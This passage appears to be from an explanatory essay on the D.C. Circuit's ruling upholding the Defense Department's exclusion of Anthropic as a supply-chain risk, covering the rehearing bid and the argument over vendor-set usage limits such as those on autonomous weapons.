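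Part of the evidence was thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and future updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges accepted that the department had broken the law's procedural rules but considered the error harmless. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This makes the danger look less immediate, though it doesn't disprove the risk, because replacing software in wartime takes time.

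Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known by early December. Until the court decides, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

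An elected government and its officers answer for the use of force, and a software supplier doesn't, so it would be strange for the supplier to veto a lawful operation already under way. In June Trump told agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can do so. But a company that states its limits before signing isn't interfering with an operation, and the department can buy from someone else. Treating the company's refusal as a security risk goes much further than buying elsewhere, because it also stops other contractors from using the product in their work for the department.

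The department's offer to stay within "lawful purposes" also depends on what the law and its own policy forbid. Neither forbids fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the department's own rule. If officials agree with the limit, they could write it into the new directive, where it would bind the department whichever company's software it used. If they disagree, another supplier's software may do what Anthropic refused to allow.
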